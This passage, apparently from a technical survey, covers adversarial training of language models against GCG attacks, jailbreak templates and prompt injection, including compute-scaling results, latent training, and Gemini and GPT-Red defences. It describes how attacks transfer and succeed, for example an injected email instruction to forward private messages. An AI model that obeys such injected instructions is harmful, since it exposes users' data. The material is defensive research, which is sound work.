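A model ten times as large needs about four times as much computation to reach the target. That is an increase, as Howe and colleagues say. But all the Pythia models had trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so a model ten times as large took ten times as much computation to pretrain. As a share of pretraining, the cost of robustness therefore falls:

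$$\frac{\text{training compute needed}}{\text{pretraining compute}}\;\propto\;N^{-0.40}$$

The largest model in the analysis has 2.6 billion weights, about 340 times as many as the smallest. According to the fit, it needs about 33 times as much computation as the smallest to become robust, but this is about 0.03% of its pretraining computation, compared with 0.3% for the smallest. The number of training texts needed falls as N^−0.42, where N is the number of weights. The computation per text is proportional to N, so the total should grow roughly as N^0.58, close to the fitted N^0.60.

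The exponent is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78, and the estimates for the other three tasks are between 0.35 and 0.49. The training schedule also varied with model size. Small models had more rounds and their attacks grew more slowly, which may have inflated their figures and made the exponent look too low. The four smallest models shared one schedule, but four sizes are too few to settle the question. There is also weak evidence that the exponent is higher among the larger models, so extrapolating to models with hundreds of billions of weights would be risky.

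The amount of adversarial training is small relative to pretraining partly because it is fine-tuning for a narrow task. The image models in earlier sections were trained adversarially from the start, on every batch.

### When both sides have more compute

Canale's analysis keeps the attacker fixed, but a real attacker can run GCG for longer. Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. If A is the attack computation per text and D is the total computation spent on adversarial training, the results for one model size follow roughly

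$$A\;\propto\;D^{\,s}\qquad\text{with } s<1$$

The exponent s was below 1 for every model size studied. If s were 0.5, doubling the compute used for adversarial training would mean the attacker needed only 1.4 times as much compute, so an attacker who also doubled their compute would more than offset the extra training. The exponent was even lower when the attacker used a new method or put the adversarial tokens in a new place.

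This comparison covers how spending grows, not total spending. The defender spends D once, while the attacker spends A on every text, so an attacker who needs to succeed on thousands of different texts may still spend more. A string that works on many texts would remove the defender's advantage.

For any given share of pretraining compute used on defence, attackers also had to use a larger share against larger models than against smaller ones. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less compute than attack if the trend continues. They extrapolate from classifiers with up to several billion weights and one main attack.

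### Searching inside the model

Searching over embeddings avoids the slow search over tokens. Continuous adversarial training, which Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a small change directly to the embeddings and refines it with PGD. The changed embeddings need not correspond to any real text. Latent adversarial training does the same with hidden activations, the numbers that a middle layer of the model passes to the next layer.

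Both methods bring the computation required back to the level of image training. With ten PGD steps and an update on both clean and changed text, training takes 8.7 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, about the same as TRADES on images.

He and colleagues compared the approaches on film reviews. Each cell gives GCG's success rate, followed by the computation per weight update in units of 10¹² FLOPs:

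| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GCG attacks, reused from a pool | 58% / 3,750 | 35% / 331 | 19% / 162 |
| Changes to embeddings | 8% / 185 | 35% / 76 | 19% / 32 |
| Changes to hidden activations | 2% / 167 | 10% / 66 | 14% / 29 |
| Low-rank version | 15% / 140 | 26% / 39 | 33% / 20 |

Latent training took between 1/22 and 1/5 of the computation of GCG training per update and produced more robust models. But the comparison favors latent training in ways the table doesn't show. The GCG-trained models had only four to seven rounds of training, and He and colleagues expect that more would have helped. The robustness test was also short, with 10 GCG iterations on 100 texts, whereas Howe's group used 128 iterations on 500 texts.

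The last row is He and colleagues' own method. It freezes the model and trains only a small correction to the activations at one layer. This correction has at most 0.02% as many parameters as the model. The method also runs the attack on a smaller copy of the model, made by removing a quarter of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks. Together, these steps cut computation per update by an average of 29.6% and peak memory by more than half compared with latent training.

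Training with the smaller copy protects the model only if the copy keeps the neurons that matter most to the loss. When He and colleagues removed a quarter of the neurons at random, GCG succeeded 95% of the time against the Pythia model, so the training had given almost no protection. When they removed the neurons that mattered least to the loss, GCG succeeded 33% of the time.

Random tokens fooled the low-rank Qwen model on 38% of the texts, while GCG, which is guided by gradients, fooled it on only 26%. The GCG figure therefore overstates the model's robustness. A blind attack beating a gradient-guided one is the warning sign described earlier for image models. He and colleagues suspect that random strings exploit a bias towards one of the two classes that their short GCG attack did not find.

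Searching inside the model can also miss attacks that work with real tokens. On the password task, GCG succeeded on 88% of texts after latent training, compared with 92% without any defence and 4% after GCG training. The password prompts are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so ten added tokens make up a large part of the input and probably push the activations well beyond the small region that latent training covers. A developer who uses latent training to save compute should therefore still test the model with real strings of tokens, especially if the inputs are short.

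### Deployed models and prompt injection

The most pressing use of adversarial training for language models is against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise new emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the user's private messages to the attacker. The attack works if the assistant treats that instruction as the user's own.

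*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on indirect prompt injections. Automated attackers wrote the injected text and revised it based on the model's responses. An attack counted as a success only if the model produced a working command that would send out private data. Adversarial fine-tuning made the model harder to attack.

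Shi and colleagues warn that many defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks fail when those attacks change slightly. They also found that a model that follows instructions better can be easier to attack, because it also follows the attacker's instructions better. They report that adversarial training did not noticeably reduce the model's ability on other tasks, but they do not consider it sufficient without other safeguards.

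OpenAI has used a similar loop for the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser. After automated testing uncovered a new class of attacks, OpenAI released a newly trained model with stronger safeguards around it. In a statement quoted by ITPro, the company said it prioritises attacks that its agents currently fail to resist, much as Howe's group favoured high-loss attacks when drawing from the pool. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

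By July 2026 the attacker had become a large model. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. The attacker trained against a group of defending models, which received rewards for resisting the attack and still completing the user's task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods.

Training the attacking model took as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest runs of post-training, the stage after pretraining. Once trained, it can write attacks for training several later models, which spreads that computation across them, whereas GCG starts a new search for every text.

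In tests against GPT‑5.1, GPT‑Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, while human testers did so in 13%. OpenAI then used GPT‑Red to train GPT‑5.6. An early version of GPT‑Red had discovered a type of attack that worked more than 95% of the time against GPT‑5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT‑5.6. GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections worked against GPT‑5.6 0.05% of the time. OpenAI also reports that GPT‑5.6 kept its normal abilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests.

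These figures do not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the successive models they compare also differ in other ways. The 0.05% success rate was also measured using GPT‑Red, the attacker that GPT‑5.6 had trained against. The test scenarios were new, but continuing to train GPT‑Red against the finished model would make the test harder. A 0.05% success rate is one in 2,000, so if attempts were independent, someone who made 2,000 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

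### Spending the compute at inference instead

A developer can also let the model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarially training them for the tasks. In one experiment, the models had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore a marked passage controlled by an attacker. The attacker tried to make them answer, for example, 42 or the correct answer plus one. In another experiment, the models looked up facts on web pages that contained injected instructions.

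In many of these settings, attack success fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The extra reasoning also improves ordinary answers. Zaremba and colleagues see its main advantage over adversarial training as not requiring the developer to predict the attack, since adversarial training needs a defined set of changes to search. They accept that adversarial training still benefits from scale on images, citing an ImageNet classifier with about a billion weights, trained on about 5 billion examples, that reached 71% robust accuracy at 4/255.

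Longer reasoning did not help in every case. Attackers seeking harmful advice often worded the request so that answering it did not clearly break the rules, and longer reasoning did not resolve the ambiguity. An attacker can also prompt the model to reason less.

Longer reasoning helped little against altered images. Images altered by a gradient attack on a different model fooled a version of o1 46% of the time. At the longest reasoning tested, they still fooled it 39% of the time, as *Get RICH or Die Scaling* points out.

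In one of that paper's experiments, a gradient attack changed an image to make a model produce a chosen sentence. Some prompts told the model to ignore text in the image. The attacker's loss is higher when the model is less likely to produce the sentence. For a model with extensive adversarial training, the instruction raised this loss from 12.4 to 21.1. The instruction made almost no difference for a moderately robust model, and it did not stop the attack on a model with no adversarial training. Reasoning and instructions therefore seem to add to robustness from training more than they replace it.

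Adversarial training also uses its extra compute once, before deployment, while longer reasoning uses more on every answer. For the largest model in Canale's analysis, reaching the 10% target took 0.03% of the pretraining compute, about as much as generating 270 million tokens with the same model. That is enough for 1,000 extra reasoning tokens on each of 270,000 answers. Pythia models do not reason in this way, so the figure is only a rough guide, but a busy service would soon exceed that number of answers. Longer reasoning suits models that handle few requests, or requests that need careful thought anyway.

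### Counting what an attack costs

Most tests of language models report how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of attempts. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object that attempts differ greatly in the compute they require. A GCG iteration on a 100-token prompt processes about 13,000 tokens in its search. Trying a jailbreak template, a fixed wording meant to get past a model's refusals, requires only an answer of a few hundred tokens. They therefore plot the success rate against the attacker's total FLOPs and record how many FLOPs the attacker needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests.

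By this measure, model size protects mainly against attacks that need a lot of compute. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models tested, with 0.5 and 7 billion weights, the compute needed to reach a 50% success rate rose 20-fold with GCG but only 2.8-fold with templates. After ten attempts, templates still succeeded on 94% of requests to the largest model. Much of the 20-fold increase comes from the extra compute needed to run a model about 15 times as large. An attacker can avoid some of that by running GCG on a small model and sending the result to a large one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this, the attack worked on 15% of requests.

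Training against one kind of attack can leave a model weaker against another. When Qwen3-4B was given extra safety training on adversarial prompts in ordinary language, the success rate of attacks from a rewriting model fell from 98% to 75%, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. This is probably because GCG's strings look nothing like the prompts in that training.

Later training can also undo earlier gains. For Tulu 3, an open model released with checkpoints from each stage of its training, attack templates succeeded on 50% of requests after supervised fine-tuning and on 90% after the final stage of reinforcement learning. A developer should therefore test the model it will release, using attacks that need little compute as well as gradient-guided ones.
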